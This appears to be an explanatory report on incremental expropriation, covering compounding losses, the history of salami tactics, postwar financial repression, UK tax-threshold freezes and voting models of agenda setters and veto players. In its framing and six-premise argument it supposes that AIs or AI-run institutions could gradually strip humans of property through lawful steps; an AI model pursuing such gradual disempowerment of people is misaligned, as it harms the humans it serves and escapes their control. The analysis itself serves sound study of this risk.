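# Incremental Expropriation: How Small Lawful Losses Add Up and Why They Meet Little Resistance

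## What is incremental expropriation, and why is it discussed for a world with advanced AI?

Incremental expropriation is the loss of nearly all of a group's property through a series of lawful steps, each too small to be worth fighting. For example, a retired teacher might live on $500,000 of shares and savings. In the first year, the legislature imposes a 1 per cent levy on financial wealth. In the second, inflation exceeds the interest rate on her savings account by three percentage points. In the third, a new rule requires her pension fund to hold government bonds that pay less than the market rate. In the fourth, voters raise the levy to 1.5 per cent. She loses no more than about 3 per cent of what she owns in any year, too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and nobody has broken a law. Yet if she lost 3 per cent of the remainder every year, she would have about half left after 23 years,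 and the losses could lawfully continue.

Taxpayers, landlords and investors have long worried about this. People who write about advanced AI have more recently started to share a version of this worry, because almost everybody would be in the teacher's position in an economy where machines do nearly all the paid work.

### What counts, and what does not

Expropriation happens when those who make or enforce the rules take property, or most of its value, without full compensation. Lawyers often use the word for compensated takings as well, such as the compulsory purchase of a field for a motorway, but this report uses the narrower sense because an owner who receives the full price is no poorer. Expropriation is incremental when every step (a levy, a rule, a bout of inflation, a vote) is lawful and modest by itself, and the steps add up to near-total loss. The requirement of near-total loss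 excludes ordinary political losses. A group that loses a tenth of its property and keeps the rest, for example, has not been expropriated in this sense.

Under this definition, incremental expropriation does not have to be planned. Ten governments in a row, each trying to balance its own budget, could bring it about without any of them wanting that result.

Open seizure reaches the same end in one step. If a decree transfers every private shareholding to the state, all the owners know what has happened, and each knows that the others know. The decree crosses a bright line, a limit so clear that everyone can see when it is crossed and expects others to react. It also far exceeds the owners' resistance threshold, which is the size of loss at which enough of them would act together to stop or reverse a step. A series of small steps works only as long as each one stays under that threshold.

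Ordinary taxation is harder to distinguish from incremental expropriation. The teacher's levy may pay for the courts and the police, without which her shares would be worth very little, and to that extent she gets something in return. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, make the related point that rich people's taxes support the legal system that forces other rich people to pay theirs. The owner's loss is therefore the levy minus whatever she gets back for it, and people have long disagreed about that amount. A tax that pays for somebody else's pension gives the teacher little in return, but it is not expropriation by itself. It is a step only if it belongs to a series that leaves the owner with close to nothing, so nobody can identify a step with certainty in the year it happens. This is a problem for the concept and, if the argument is right, much of the reason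 owners let the steps pass.

An owner's share of the economy can also shrink while her wealth grows. Suppose the teacher's holdings double while the economy grows tenfold. She is then twice as rich, but her share of the economy is a fifth of what it was. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to AI without a sudden takeover, calls this relative disempowerment and distinguishes it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in the middle of a rich economy.

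Even absolute disempowerment can happen without expropriation. In one mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable. Prices alone could leave the teacher destitute, without any levy or vote, while every property title remained intact. Still, a smaller share probably makes expropriation easier, because it buys less political influence and so leaves owners less able to block the next levy.

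### Four channels

Value can leave an owner lawfully in at least four ways.

- Taxation transfers part of her income, or part of the asset itself, to the treasury.
- Inflation reduces what a fixed sum of money will buy, to the benefit of those who owe money or issue it.
- Regulation leaves her the title but limits what she may do with the property or charge for it, so that a tenant or a competitor gets some of the value.
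- Voting lets a majority, whether of citizens or of shareholders, adopt a division of property that favours its own members over everyone else.

Voting overlaps with the others, because democracies set taxes and regulations by voting. It is listed separately because it also applies within companies, where a shareholder majority can dilute everyone else by issuing new shares to its friends, with no government involved.

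An owner's exposure to expropriation depends a good deal on the form of her claim. Trammell and Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, rank proposals for sharing the income of a fully automated economy by how much control they give citizens. Under a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, citizens control the capital only by electing the people who tax and regulate firms. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns shares and distributes the dividends, also gives them control through the state's votes as a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares of her own, which pay dividends wherever the company moves. Someone who lives on the cash payment is the easiest to impoverish, because she may own no capital and a legislature can cut her real income by failing to raise the payment in line with prices.

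### Salami tactics

Taking something large in small pieces is usually called "salami tactics". Most accounts credit the phrase to Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's communist leader after the Second World War, but that attribution is doubtful.

Rákosi did use the salami image, in a lecture to his party's school on 29 February 1952, but he was describing the treatment of a rival party, not property. The Smallholders' Party had won 56 per cent of the vote in November 1945, against 17 per cent for the communists, who then pressed it to expel its own members singly and in small groups until it fell apart. The published Hungarian text, Rákosi (1952), in *Népi demokráciánk útja*, has "nevezték akkor", roughly "they called it at the time". The English version, Rakosi (1952), in *How we took over Hungary*, has "we called", which suggests that the communists coined the phrase. *Salami and Reparations*, a hostile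 account of the same years, gives "In those days this was called", which is closer to the Hungarian. The image was older than the lecture. *Salami Tactics*, Popik's online entry on the history of the expression, reproduces an Oxford English Dictionary citation from June 1947, which reports talk in Budapest that Rákosi had eaten the last of the salami.

The link between the salami metaphor and property seems to come partly from journalism. TIME's 1952 report of the lecture placed the metaphor next to the mention of banks and mines. In the Hungarian text, the passage on banks and mines comes thirteen pages before the salami passage and does not mention salami, but it describes the method better. The communists weighed the likely reaction to each demand, began with modest claims so that opponents would find it hard to unite, and raised the claims later. They nationalised industry this way in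 four or five stages.

Rákosi's story calls for caution because he was boasting after the event. Mazower (1998), in *Dark Continent*, treats salami tactics as a pattern that commentators imposed with hindsight on a muddled and opportunistic process. Rákosi also did not take everything in slices. His party insisted on the whole of the State Security Authority from the first day, with Soviet troops in the country. A secret police force therefore backed the small steps that followed, unlike the levy in the teacher's case.

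The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its general form in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about threats and bargaining between states. He joked that a child must have invented salami tactics. A parent tells the child to stay out of the water, so the child sits on the bank with his feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he starts wading, and soon the parent is shouting at him not to swim out of sight. The parent had a threat ready for a child who went "in", but the child never clearly went in at any one moment. Schelling thought the superpowers treated each other's commitments the same way, beginning "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" (quoted in the international-relations article *Salami Tactics*).

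That article, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, turns the intuition into a model with two moves. One state changes the facts on the ground; its rival then either accepts the change or retaliates. The rival should accept when retaliation would cost more than the influence, present and future, that it expects to save by retaliating. From this the article derives five conditions that favour the tactic:

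1. retaliation is costly for the rival;
2. the change is hard to reverse;
3. the change is cheap to make;
4. the rival does not much fear further moves;
5. the state expects further gains.

The fourth condition matters most for property. The teacher's first levy costs her 5,000 dollars, and a campaign against it would cost more, so she pays. If she expected forty more years of levies, she should compare their total with the cost of a campaign and fight the first one. Salami tactics therefore work best on people who expect each loss to be the last, and the article notes that states have a strong incentive to present every move as legitimate and limited.

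The article cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been roughly nine times more likely to gain territory by a fait accompli than by a coercive threat. Such gains are therefore common among states, though the figure does not show how often small ones add up to a complete takeover. The pattern may not carry over fully to property, because owners are in a different position from a rival state. They have no foreign ministry to retaliate on their behalf, which helps the taker. But a legislature usually debates a levy in public and owners can vote, whereas a fait accompli happens without the other side's consent.

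### Humans as rentiers

Rentiers, people who live on income from property rather than work, are a minority today. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of US output has gone to labour for over a century, and they argue that AI could break this pattern where earlier machines did not. The calculator took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. An AI system that can do both leaves no obvious next job for people to move into. As labour's share of income fell towards zero, people would live on capital they own or on transfers from the state.

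Both sources of income are claims defined by rules. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on taxing their wages has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. People who live on these claims have less to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. They also argue that people who saw the danger would have weaker institutions through which to resist it, because companies that profit from replacing humans would spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. The argument describes mechanisms and can't yet be checked directly, because no country has had a labour share of income anywhere near zero.

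Their claim is also broader than incremental expropriation, because it concerns human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People could lose much of that influence while keeping their savings.

Trammell and Ho describe a similar worry but suggest that it may be too fatalistic. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after industrialisation, perhaps because factories needed literate workers in cities, and such workers could organise. If workers are no longer needed, they might lose their rights too. But essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour the market does not value much, above all the elderly, and these transfers need not end. Trammell and Ho still see why people would want a stronger guarantee. The option at the far end of their ranking is shares combined with "kill switches", devices that would let citizens shut down or destroy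 the machines they own, much as workers now shut down a factory by walking out. They admit that this might sound cartoonish, and offer it mainly to show where the reasoning leads.

The elderly are a good precedent for supporting people who don't work, but a weaker one for a world with advanced AI. Pensioners vote in large numbers, they have children among the taxpayers, and most of those taxpayers expect to grow old themselves. It isn't obvious that any of these reasons would persuade an AI to support people who don't work.

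### The argument in six premises

The case for expecting incremental expropriation in such a world runs as follows.

1. Losses compound. A small percentage loss, repeated for long enough and not offset by returns, leaves an owner with almost nothing.
2. Each step can be lawfully adopted. Some majority will gain from it, or think so, even if nearly everyone is poorer by the end.
3. Owners do not combine against any one step. They are diffuse owners, many people who each hold a small part of the total and have no standing organisation, and a single step costs each of them less than resistance would.
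4. Perception adjusts. People judge a change against the recent past, a habit known as the shifting baseline, so earlier losses drop out of the comparison.
5. Law does not add the steps together. Courts examine the measure in front of them, and it is modest.
6. AIs would have the motive and the means. They, or the institutions that run on them, would gain from human property and could get the steps adopted.

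If all six hold, humans could lose nearly everything they own without an open seizure at any point.

The first five premises are not specific to AI. If they are true, they should also hold for human owners under human governments, and there should be historical cases of people who lost nearly everything in this way. The sixth premise, which is about AI, is the most disputed, because AIs that rely on the same property rules as humans might prefer to leave those rules alone.

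The argument could also hold if only one obstacle to resistance were present, since owners will keep losing if they either fail to notice the losses or cannot organise against them. But it does depend on the size of the losses, because an owner whose returns exceed them gets richer, however many levies the legislature passes.

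## How do small losses add up to nearly everything?

If an owner loses a share t of her property every year and earns nothing on the rest, she has (1 − t)^n of the original left after n years. At 2 per cent a year, a holding of 100 falls to about 36 after 50 years and 13 after 100. Each year's loss is a little smaller than the last, because it is a percentage of a smaller holding, so she never quite reaches zero.

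The halving time, the number of years it takes her to lose half, is ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − t). Dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives nearly the same answer.

| Yearly loss | Halving time | Left of 100 after 50 years | Left of 100 after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 61 | 37 |
| 2% | 34 years | 36 | 13 |
| 3% | 23 years | 22 | 5 |
| 4.4% | 15 years | 10 | 1 |

A loss of 1 per cent a year would hardly count as expropriation within a lifetime, but several losses of about that size add up quickly. If the retired teacher pays a 1.5 per cent levy and loses a further 1 per cent to each of inflation, regulatory costs and the dilution of her shares, she keeps 95.6 per cent of what she had each year (0.985 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). After 50 years she has about 10 of her original 100, compared with 47 if she had paid only the levy.

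These figures leave out the return on her investments. With a yearly return r, her holding is multiplied each year by (1 + r)(1 − t), so a return of about 4.6 per cent would cancel all four losses. At 7 per cent, her money would triple in 50 years, but without the losses it would grow to 29 times the starting amount. Whatever the return, the losses would take about nine-tenths of what she would otherwise have after 50 years.

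But a rentier cannot reinvest everything, because she has to live on the returns. Suppose the teacher earns 5 per cent on her $500,000 and spends $20,000 a year in today's money. Her savings would grow for as long as she lived if there were no losses, but with them she would run out in about 26 years. Unlike someone who still earns a wage, she can't stop drawing on her savings and wait for better times.

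### Getting richer with a smaller share

Suppose AI raises economic growth to 20 per cent a year, far above anything a large economy has sustained, and the teacher's holding grows by 15 per cent a year after taxes and spending. Her share is multiplied by 1.15/1.20 each year and falls to about 12 per cent of its starting value in 50 years. Her holding meanwhile grows about a thousandfold, from $500,000 to over $500 million. Her loss is only relative, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that general prosperity could hide a shift of this kind.

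Her relative loss becomes an absolute one if the price of something she can't do without rises faster than her income. Land is the obvious example, because its supply can barely grow. Suppose she starts by spending a tenth of her income on land and energy. If their prices rise with the economy, at 20 per cent a year, while her income rises at 15 per cent, she will spend 84 per cent of her income on them after 50 years and all of it after 54. Energy prices may well rise more slowly, because building more power stations can hold them down. Kulveit and colleagues add that an economy built around AI might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that humans need, in which case even a large fortune might not buy the necessities.

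Owning her home outright would protect the teacher from rising rents but not from a tax on the land's market value. If companies running data centres bid up the price of land by 20 per cent a year, her tax would rise as fast even if the rate stayed the same, whether humans or AIs set that rate. She could sell for an enormous sum, but would then face the same inflated prices for another home.

Well-meaning economists might recommend such a tax. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that taxes on fixed resources such as unimproved land would become more valuable as income from labour declined. These taxes do not discourage production, because the land exists whether or not it is taxed.

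### Savers after 1945

People who lent to their governments after the Second World War are the best-measured case of slow loss through inflation. Governments held interest rates below free-market levels, often below inflation, and made it hard for savers to put their money elsewhere. Economists call this financial repression.

In *The Liquidation of Government Debt*, Reinhart and Sbrancia (2014) measured how much governments gained when inflation exceeded the interest rate on their debt. They studied 12 countries from 1945 to 1980, with shorter series for some. Seven had built up large war debts (the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Belgium and Australia), and five had not (Sweden, Ireland, India, South Africa and Argentina). For each country, they reconstructed the government's debt year by year, averaged the interest rates on all its bonds and loans, weighted by size, and subtracted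 inflation. When the result was negative, lenders lost more to inflation than they earned in interest. Multiplying that negative rate by the domestic debt gives the government's gain, which they call the liquidation effect.

It averaged between 0.3 and 4 per cent of GDP a year, depending on the country. In the countries with large war debts, it averaged 6.8 per cent of GDP a year in 1945–1956, when the debts were largest, then 0.2 per cent in 1957–1968 and 1.0 per cent in 1969–1980.

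A positive interest rate can also cost savers money if a free market would have paid more. Reinhart and Sbrancia could not observe a free-market rate, because nearly every country had controls, so they assumed it would have been 1, 2 or 3 per cent after inflation. On those assumptions, governments saved roughly 1 to 5 per cent of GDP a year. The American government saved 1 to 2.1 per cent a year, and the upper figure adds up to 76 per cent of one year's GDP over the whole period.

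In the first version of their paper, Reinhart and Sbrancia (2011) estimated the yearly liquidation of American and British debt at 3 to 4 per cent of GDP. Their 2014 draft lowers the estimate to 2 to 3½ per cent and counts only the years with negative rates.

British government debt paid an average of −1.7 per cent a year after inflation. A lender who reinvested all the interest at that rate for 36 years would have kept about 54 of every 100 pounds in purchasing power. At the American average of −0.3 per cent, she would have kept about 90. These figures are rough because the study's main estimates cover what governments paid and exclude changes in bond prices. They also probably understate the losses a little, because rates that vary from year to year compound to a larger loss than a steady rate with the same average, and these rates varied widely. The American rate, for example, was −13.6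 per cent in 1946.

So the British lender lost nearly half her money over a working lifetime, through a policy that few people would call confiscation. That loss is serious, but it is not near-total. Argentina's average rate of −21.5 per cent would have reduced 100 to about 0.02 over the same period, but losing a fifth every year is not a small loss.

These savers could often have seen the loss coming. Reinhart and Sbrancia estimated how much inflation people would have expected, and found that inflation was a surprise in only 15 to 28 per cent of the years with negative rates, though they admit that such estimates are shaky. But savers had nowhere better to put their money. Exchange controls kept it in the country, caps on deposit rates made bank accounts even worse than government bonds, and from 1933 to 1974 Americans could not legally hold gold bullion. In 1951 the US Treasury offered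 to swap bonds that investors could sell for 29-year bonds that they couldn't. William McChesney Martin, the Treasury official responsible, agreed that this was a trick, "an attempt to lock up as much as possible of these longer-term issues".

Economic growth also helped shrink the debts relative to GDP, but it does not explain the speed. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain took over 40 years to bring its debt down from 260 per cent of GDP to about 100 per cent. After the Second World War, a comparable reduction took 20 years, although growth was about 2.5 per cent a year in both periods.

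The bondholders' loss was partly offset because they were also taxpayers, and would otherwise have had to repay some of the war debt through higher taxes. Keynes had preferred a single open levy on capital, but thought no government was likely to adopt one.

### Frozen tax thresholds

Inflation can also raise taxes without anyone changing a tax rate. If a tax threshold stays fixed in pounds while wages and prices rise, more of each person's income falls above it, which is called fiscal drag. A Conservative government froze Britain's income tax thresholds, and in November 2025 the Labour chancellor, Rachel Reeves, extended the freeze by three years to April 2031.

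The personal allowance, the amount people can earn before they pay income tax, is frozen at £12,570. The accountancy body ICAEW reports in *Follow the numbers* (2025) that it would have been £15,480 in 2025–26 if it had risen with prices. The difference costs someone on the basic rate of 20 per cent about £580 a year. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates in *Personal tax and benefits* (2025) that the newest extension of the freeze will cost a higher-rate employee £600 in 2030–31 and a basic-rate employee £220, an amount few people would organise a campaign over.

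The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, expected the extension alone to raise £8.0 billion nationally in 2029–30, according to Workplace Journal's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025). By March 2026 it expected the whole freeze to raise £67 billion a year by the end of the decade, as GB News' *Rachel Reeves's stealth tax raid on working people* reports. That is about eight times the yield of the extension. The OBR also expected 6.1 million more people to pay income tax than if thresholds had followed inflation.

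Most of this money comes from wages, but pensions, rents and interest are also taxable, and owners faced other increases at the same time. Cyprus Mail's *UK chancellor extends income tax threshold freeze to 2030-31* (2025) reports that Reeves's 2025 Budget raised the tax rates on dividends, property and savings income, to bring in £2.1 billion, and introduced an annual tax on homes worth more than £2 million, to bring in £0.4 billion. Eleven months later, the next Budget raised the rates on savings and property income again, which OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) estimates will bring in about £0.8 billion a year.

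Freezing thresholds could not take everything by itself, however. Even if Britain never raised them again, the average tax rate would only rise gradually towards the top rate of income tax, now 45 per cent on earnings. To take more than that, a government would have to raise the top rate or tax the asset as well as the income, and people are more likely to notice either change.

### Why the rate won't stay constant

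The formula assumes that the owner does nothing for 50 years, but real owners react to taxes. Before the 2024 Budget, for example, many British investors expected capital gains tax to rise and sold assets early. The OBR's revised estimate is that they brought forward about £5.8 billion of tax liabilities. But £4.3 billion of that would have fallen due later in the same tax year anyway, so these investors mostly changed the date of their sales and still paid tax. The episode shows that owners react quickly to an expected tax, but it is weaker evidence that they escape it.

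Argentine savers partly escaped by moving their money abroad in spite of the controls. This reduced domestic debt from nearly all of Argentina's public debt at the end of the Second World War to less than half by the early 1980s. Argentina's interest rates were roughly ten times as negative as Britain's, but Reinhart and Sbrancia found that the two governments gained about the same amount from negative rates, relative to GDP. The Argentine government gained no more because it had driven away most of the savings it could tax this way.

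This limits what the taker can collect, but it may leave the owners who stay worse off. Suppose a government needs a fixed sum and raises it with a 2 per cent levy, and then half the capital leaves. The government has to levy 4 per cent on the remaining half to raise the same sum, which cuts the halving time from 34 years to 17. Rich owners with good advisers usually find it easiest to leave, while landowners can't take their land with them.

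Owners can also respond by saving less and spending more. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return on capital, which people need before they will invest, from rents, which are returns above that. A tax on the normal return discourages investment and leaves less capital to tax later, so a patient taker would hold back. In a simple model, Korinek and Lockwood find that the best yearly rate for humans to tax capital owned by autonomous AI systems equals the human discount rate, which they put at around 4 per cent. That rate would reduce an idle holding from 100 to 13 over 50 years, but it would hardly slow AI capital growing at 20 per cent. By the same logic, AIs that taxed humans might prefer to keep the human holding growing. A series of short-sighted governments, each wanting money before the next election, has less reason to be careful.

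Finally, the steps can stop or be reversed. British governments have repeatedly planned to raise fuel duty, but the OBR notes that they have not done so since 2011–12, and in 2022 they cut it by 5p a litre. Inflation has therefore reduced the real value of the tax instead of the taxpayer's income. To last 50 years, the teacher's loss of 4.4 per cent a year would have to continue through at least ten British parliaments, any of which could repeal it.

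## How can a majority approve every step when almost everyone loses by the end?

Voters who could repeal a levy may keep approving new ones, even when nearly all of them end up poorer. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara own 100 each. An agenda setter, the person who decides which proposals come to a vote, owns nothing and cannot vote. Her first proposal takes 3 from Anna and gives 1 each to Ben, Clara and the setter. Ben and Clara vote for it. Her second proposal takes 3 from Ben on the same terms, her third takes 3 from Clara, and then she starts again with Anna.

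Every proposal passes by two votes to one. After three votes, each owner has 99 and the setter has 3. After 270 votes, each owner has 10 and the setter has 270. Each owner was on the winning side 180 times and gained 180 in total, but lost 270 in the other 90 votes.

### The moving status quo

The setter's method works because each approved division becomes the status quo for the next vote. If a proposal fails, the owners keep what the previous vote left them, not the 100 they began with.

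Suppose instead that a failed proposal restored the original holdings. The first proposal would still pass. The second would leave Anna and Ben with 98 each and Clara with 102, so Anna and Ben would both vote against it to get back to 100, and the series would end there. But most tax law does have a moving status quo, because a tax rate stays in force until the legislature changes it.

The owners also have to be short-sighted, at least in this simple version. Ben compares 101 with 100 and does not ask what the setter will propose next. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) recounts Richard McKelvey's 1976 finding that a setter facing short-sighted voters can often reach any outcome she likes by putting proposals in the right order. She can do this because majority preferences can go round in circles, as when one majority prefers B to A, another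 prefers C to B, and a third prefers A to C.

If only one owner sees the danger, she will probably do worse than the others. Suppose Anna votes against everything. Proposals that take from Ben or Clara fail, because Anna joins the victim, but proposals that take from Anna still pass. If the setter makes only proposals that take from Anna, she has 1 left after 33 votes, while Ben and Clara have 133 each. It takes two owners to stop the setter. Anna and Ben could agree to reject any proposal that takes from either of them, though this would not protect Clara. Economists who have modelled voters with foresight disagree about whether such an agreement would form and last.

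### Drift towards a veto player

Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studied a game with three players who look ahead. In every period they divide a fixed sum, which is more like sharing a yearly income than dividing a stock of wealth. One player, picked at random with equal chances, proposes a division. One of the three has a veto, so a proposal passes only with that player's vote and at least one other. If it fails, the players divide the sum as they did in the previous period.

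Nunnari proved that this game has an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own) where the veto player's share gets as close to the whole sum as one likes. This holds for any starting division, however much the players care about the future.

The veto player first needs one of the others to have nothing, and may accept a smaller share for a while to get there. Suppose he then has 40 out of 100, Anna has 60 and Ben has nothing. Ben will sell his vote for a fraction δ/(3 − 2δ) of Anna's share, where δ, the discount factor, is what a dollar at the next vote is worth today. If δ is 0.75, the fraction is one half, so the veto player proposes 70 for himself, 30 for Ben and nothing for Anna. The next time he proposes, Anna has nothing and sells her vote for 15, which leaves him with 85.

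Ben holds out for 30 because he knows that a larger share for the veto player leaves less for Ben to take when it is his turn to propose. Anna and Ben can still take from each other on their turns, but the veto player no longer accepts any cut, so his share can only stay the same or rise. Nunnari calls this a ratchet effect.

Patient voters demand a larger share in return for their votes, which slows the drift. Suppose the players vote once a year and discount the future at 4 per cent, which makes δ about 0.96. The other two then lose only a ninth of their joint share each time the veto player proposes, which happens every three years on average. They would still lose nine-tenths of it in about 60 years, not much longer than the 50 years it took the retired teacher's four small losses to have the same effect.

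But this is only one equilibrium. If δ is below 0.6, full appropriation by the veto player is the only division that can last. Above 0.68, the game also has equilibria in which all three players keep something permanently. People who vote every year and discount at 4 per cent are well above 0.68, so the theory alone does not imply that they would lose everything. Nunnari favours the bleaker equilibrium because it is mathematically better behaved, in that a small change in the starting division leads to only a small change in what the players do. This is a reasonable criterion, but real voters might coordinate on an equilibrium without this property that leaves them richer.

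Taking away the veto player's right to propose would protect the others. In Nunnari's preferred class of equilibria, a veto player who can never propose keeps only his original share. If he has even a small chance of proposing, he still ends up with everything, but it takes longer.

### What people did in the laboratory

Nunnari tested the theory on 96 students at the University of California, San Diego, in eight sessions between November 2012 and February 2013. In each session, 12 students formed four committees of three, each with one veto player. In every round they divided 60 tokens, worth $2, starting from a division the computer picked at random. A die roll then decided whether the game continued, with probability 0.75 in the "patient" sessions and 0.5 in the "impatient" ones, where players had less reason to care about later rounds. The students changed committees between games, for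 a total of 160 patient committees and 320 impatient ones.

The veto player's average share rose as a game went on, and rose faster in impatient committees. When veto players proposed, they mostly took tokens from the richer of the other two players and gave some to the poorer, as the theory predicts. In proposals that passed in patient committees, the richer player lost 17 tokens on average, the poorer gained about 9, and the veto player gained about 8. In impatient committees, the veto player gained nearly 13.

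Nunnari also measured how often a division stayed in the same broad category from one round to the next:

| Division at the start of the round | Stayed, patient committees | Stayed, impatient committees |
|---|---|---|
| Veto player has at least two-thirds | 98% | 97% |
| Everyone has at least a quarter | 80% | 55% |
| The other two share most of it | 67% | 29% |

The first row supports the theory, because almost no committee took power back from a dominant veto player. The other two rows go against it. In Nunnari's equilibrium, committees should have abandoned both kinds of division at once, yet patient committees usually kept them.

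The votes do not support the explanation that the two weaker players were protecting each other. If they had been, each should have been more willing to support a veto player's proposal when it treated the other well. In patient committees, how the other player fared made no measurable difference to their votes, and in impatient ones they were slightly less likely to support a proposal that favoured the other player. They may just have been reluctant to change a division that seemed fair.

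The games were also short, averaging four rounds in patient committees and two in impatient ones. Patient committees gave the veto player a share of two-thirds or more in only 36 per cent of rounds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that shares drift towards a veto player, but it can't show that people would let this continue until they had almost nothing.

### An agenda setter with a deadline

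In the model by Ali and colleagues, a single agenda setter can take everything without having a veto. She makes all the proposals, and voters approve or reject each one by simple majority. The number of rounds is fixed and known to everyone, and only the division that survives the last round takes effect. The setter cannot commit to future proposals, and the voters correctly predict what she will do.

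Earlier work had suggested that if the setter has to announce her whole list of proposals in advance, voters who look ahead can block many outcomes that short-sighted voters would accept. Ali and colleagues let her choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, and found that this restores her power completely.

We can apply their reasoning to the three owners with 100 each. Suppose an owner votes for a proposal only if she will end up at least 1 better off than if it were rejected, and everyone can predict which owner the setter will target. The final holdings then depend on the number of rounds.

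| Rounds | Anna | Ben | Clara | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 101 | 101 | 0 | 98 |
| Two | 102 | 0 | 1 | 197 |
| Three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 297 |

With one round, the setter takes everything from Clara and pays Anna and Ben 1 each for their votes. With two rounds, the owners know that if they reject the first proposal, they will end up with 101, 101 and 0. The setter therefore needs an outcome that two of them prefer. Clara would rather have 1 than nothing, and Anna would rather have 102 than 101, so both support a path that ruins Ben.

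With three rounds, the owners know that rejecting the first proposal leads to 102, 0 and 1. Accepting it leads to 0, 1 and 2, which leaves Ben and Clara each 1 better off, so they vote for it. Clara does so even though the proposal takes her entire 100, because she expects to lose nearly all of it anyway and this way she ends up with 2 instead of 1.

If the three owners had rejected every proposal, each would have kept 100. But none of them can rely on the others to do so, because in the last round two owners will always accept a little extra at the third's expense. The third has no later vote in which to reward them for refusing or punish them for accepting.

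The setter's success depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. It holds if, for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is another outcome that both she and a majority of voters strictly prefer. If it holds and there are enough rounds, she gets her favourite outcome, or comes arbitrarily close to it, from any starting point. If the condition fails, she sometimes can't do this.

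Dividing money always meets the condition. As long as some voter has something left, the setter can take it, keep part and divide the rest among the other voters. The condition usually fails when voters are choosing only one number, such as the length of the school year, because no majority will approve a move past the number the median voter prefers. The setter can get around this by adding payments to the proposal, which turns any decision into a division of money.

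Requiring a larger majority slows the setter surprisingly little. Three rounds are enough under any rule that requires up to two-thirds of the votes, and about ten under a rule that requires nine-tenths. The result fails only if some voter has a veto.

### Voters who protect one another

Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, also gave one person, the setter, the sole right to propose, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their model has no last round of voting, and the setter can reopen the question as often as she likes.

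In their main example, a setter and two voters divide ten indivisible units, and the setter also votes. At the start, the setter has 3, Anna has 3 and Ben has 4. If they could vote only once, the setter would propose 7 for herself, 3 for Anna and nothing for Ben. Anna would be no worse off and would agree.

If the setter can make a second proposal, Anna should refuse the first. Once Ben has nothing, he has no reason to vote against giving all ten units to the setter, so Anna would soon lose her 3 as well. She therefore rejects any proposal that leaves Ben with less than 3. The setter can then get at most 4 units, a gain of one, with 3 each for Anna and Ben.

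Anna protects Ben's holding because, if he were poor, the setter could buy his vote for little and use it against her. She doesn't need to like Ben or care about fairness. Some people similarly expect AIs to protect human property for fear of being expropriated next.

In the three-player version, the setter can gain at most the difference between the two voters' holdings. If both voters start with 5 units and she starts with nothing, she can't take anything. Contrary to the usual view of salami tactics, the setter does better with one large taking that nobody can reopen than with the freedom to take a little at a time. Diermeier and Fong conclude that she would give up the right to reconsider if she could. They also apply the argument to autocrats, who often need the support of a majority of the elite, and they include land and property among the policies a ruler can reopen.

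Mutual protection can leave some people out. An earlier draft, Diermeier and Fong's *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (2008), has an example in which a setter and four voters divide ten dollars. The setter starts with nothing and the voters have 1, 2, 3 and 4. In one possible result, the setter gets 4, three voters get 2 each, and the voter who started with 4 gets nothing. Those three voters can block any further proposal without the fourth, so a rich minority could lose everything while the majority remained safe.

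Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, extended mutual protection to Nunnari's game. They found that the two players without a veto can protect each other from expropriation if they are patient and start with large holdings. They looked for a "coalition-proof" equilibrium, roughly one in which no group of players could do better by switching together to another plan that they would actually carry out. Nunnari's drift to full appropriation can fail this test because both victims would gain from agreeing to block the veto player.

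The outcome also depends on how often the veto player proposes. In an earlier version, Sethi and Verriest found that if his probability of proposing is below a certain threshold, he can take everything by bribing the other two in turn, as in Nunnari's equilibrium. Above that threshold, the other two can form a lasting block against him, because the more often he proposes, the more dangerous he is and the more reason they have to stay together. He might therefore gain by letting them propose more often. Sethi and Verriest compare this to a king who hands some of his power to the nobility and the bourgeoisie.

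Sethi and Verriest also report that their results fit the existing experimental data better than earlier models do. This is plausible because patient committees kept equal divisions more often than Nunnari's theory allows. A better test would run for more rounds and let the two weaker players talk to each other.

### Why the results differ

The deadline explains most of why Ali and colleagues disagree with Diermeier and Fong. In a known last round, Anna has no future bargaining position to protect by defending Ben. Ali and colleagues accept this and conclude that a setter should invent a deadline if there isn't a real one. The setter would prefer a moderate number of rounds to either a single vote or a process that never ends.

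Real legislatures face both situations. Ali and colleagues have in mind decisions such as a budget, which a legislature must settle before the financial year begins. But the same legislature will vote on another budget next year, and voters who remember how they were treated may behave more like Anna in the open-ended game. The open-ended models are probably closer to reality for losses spread over decades.

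In the open-ended models, results depend on whether the victims expect to propose anything themselves. If Anna will never be the setter, Ben's poverty can only hurt her. If she might be the setter next time, his poverty also helps her, because she could buy his vote cheaply. Diermeier and Fong note that in models where the right to propose passes randomly between players, each proposer in turn can end up taking everything. The others don't protect one another because they hope to have a turn themselves.

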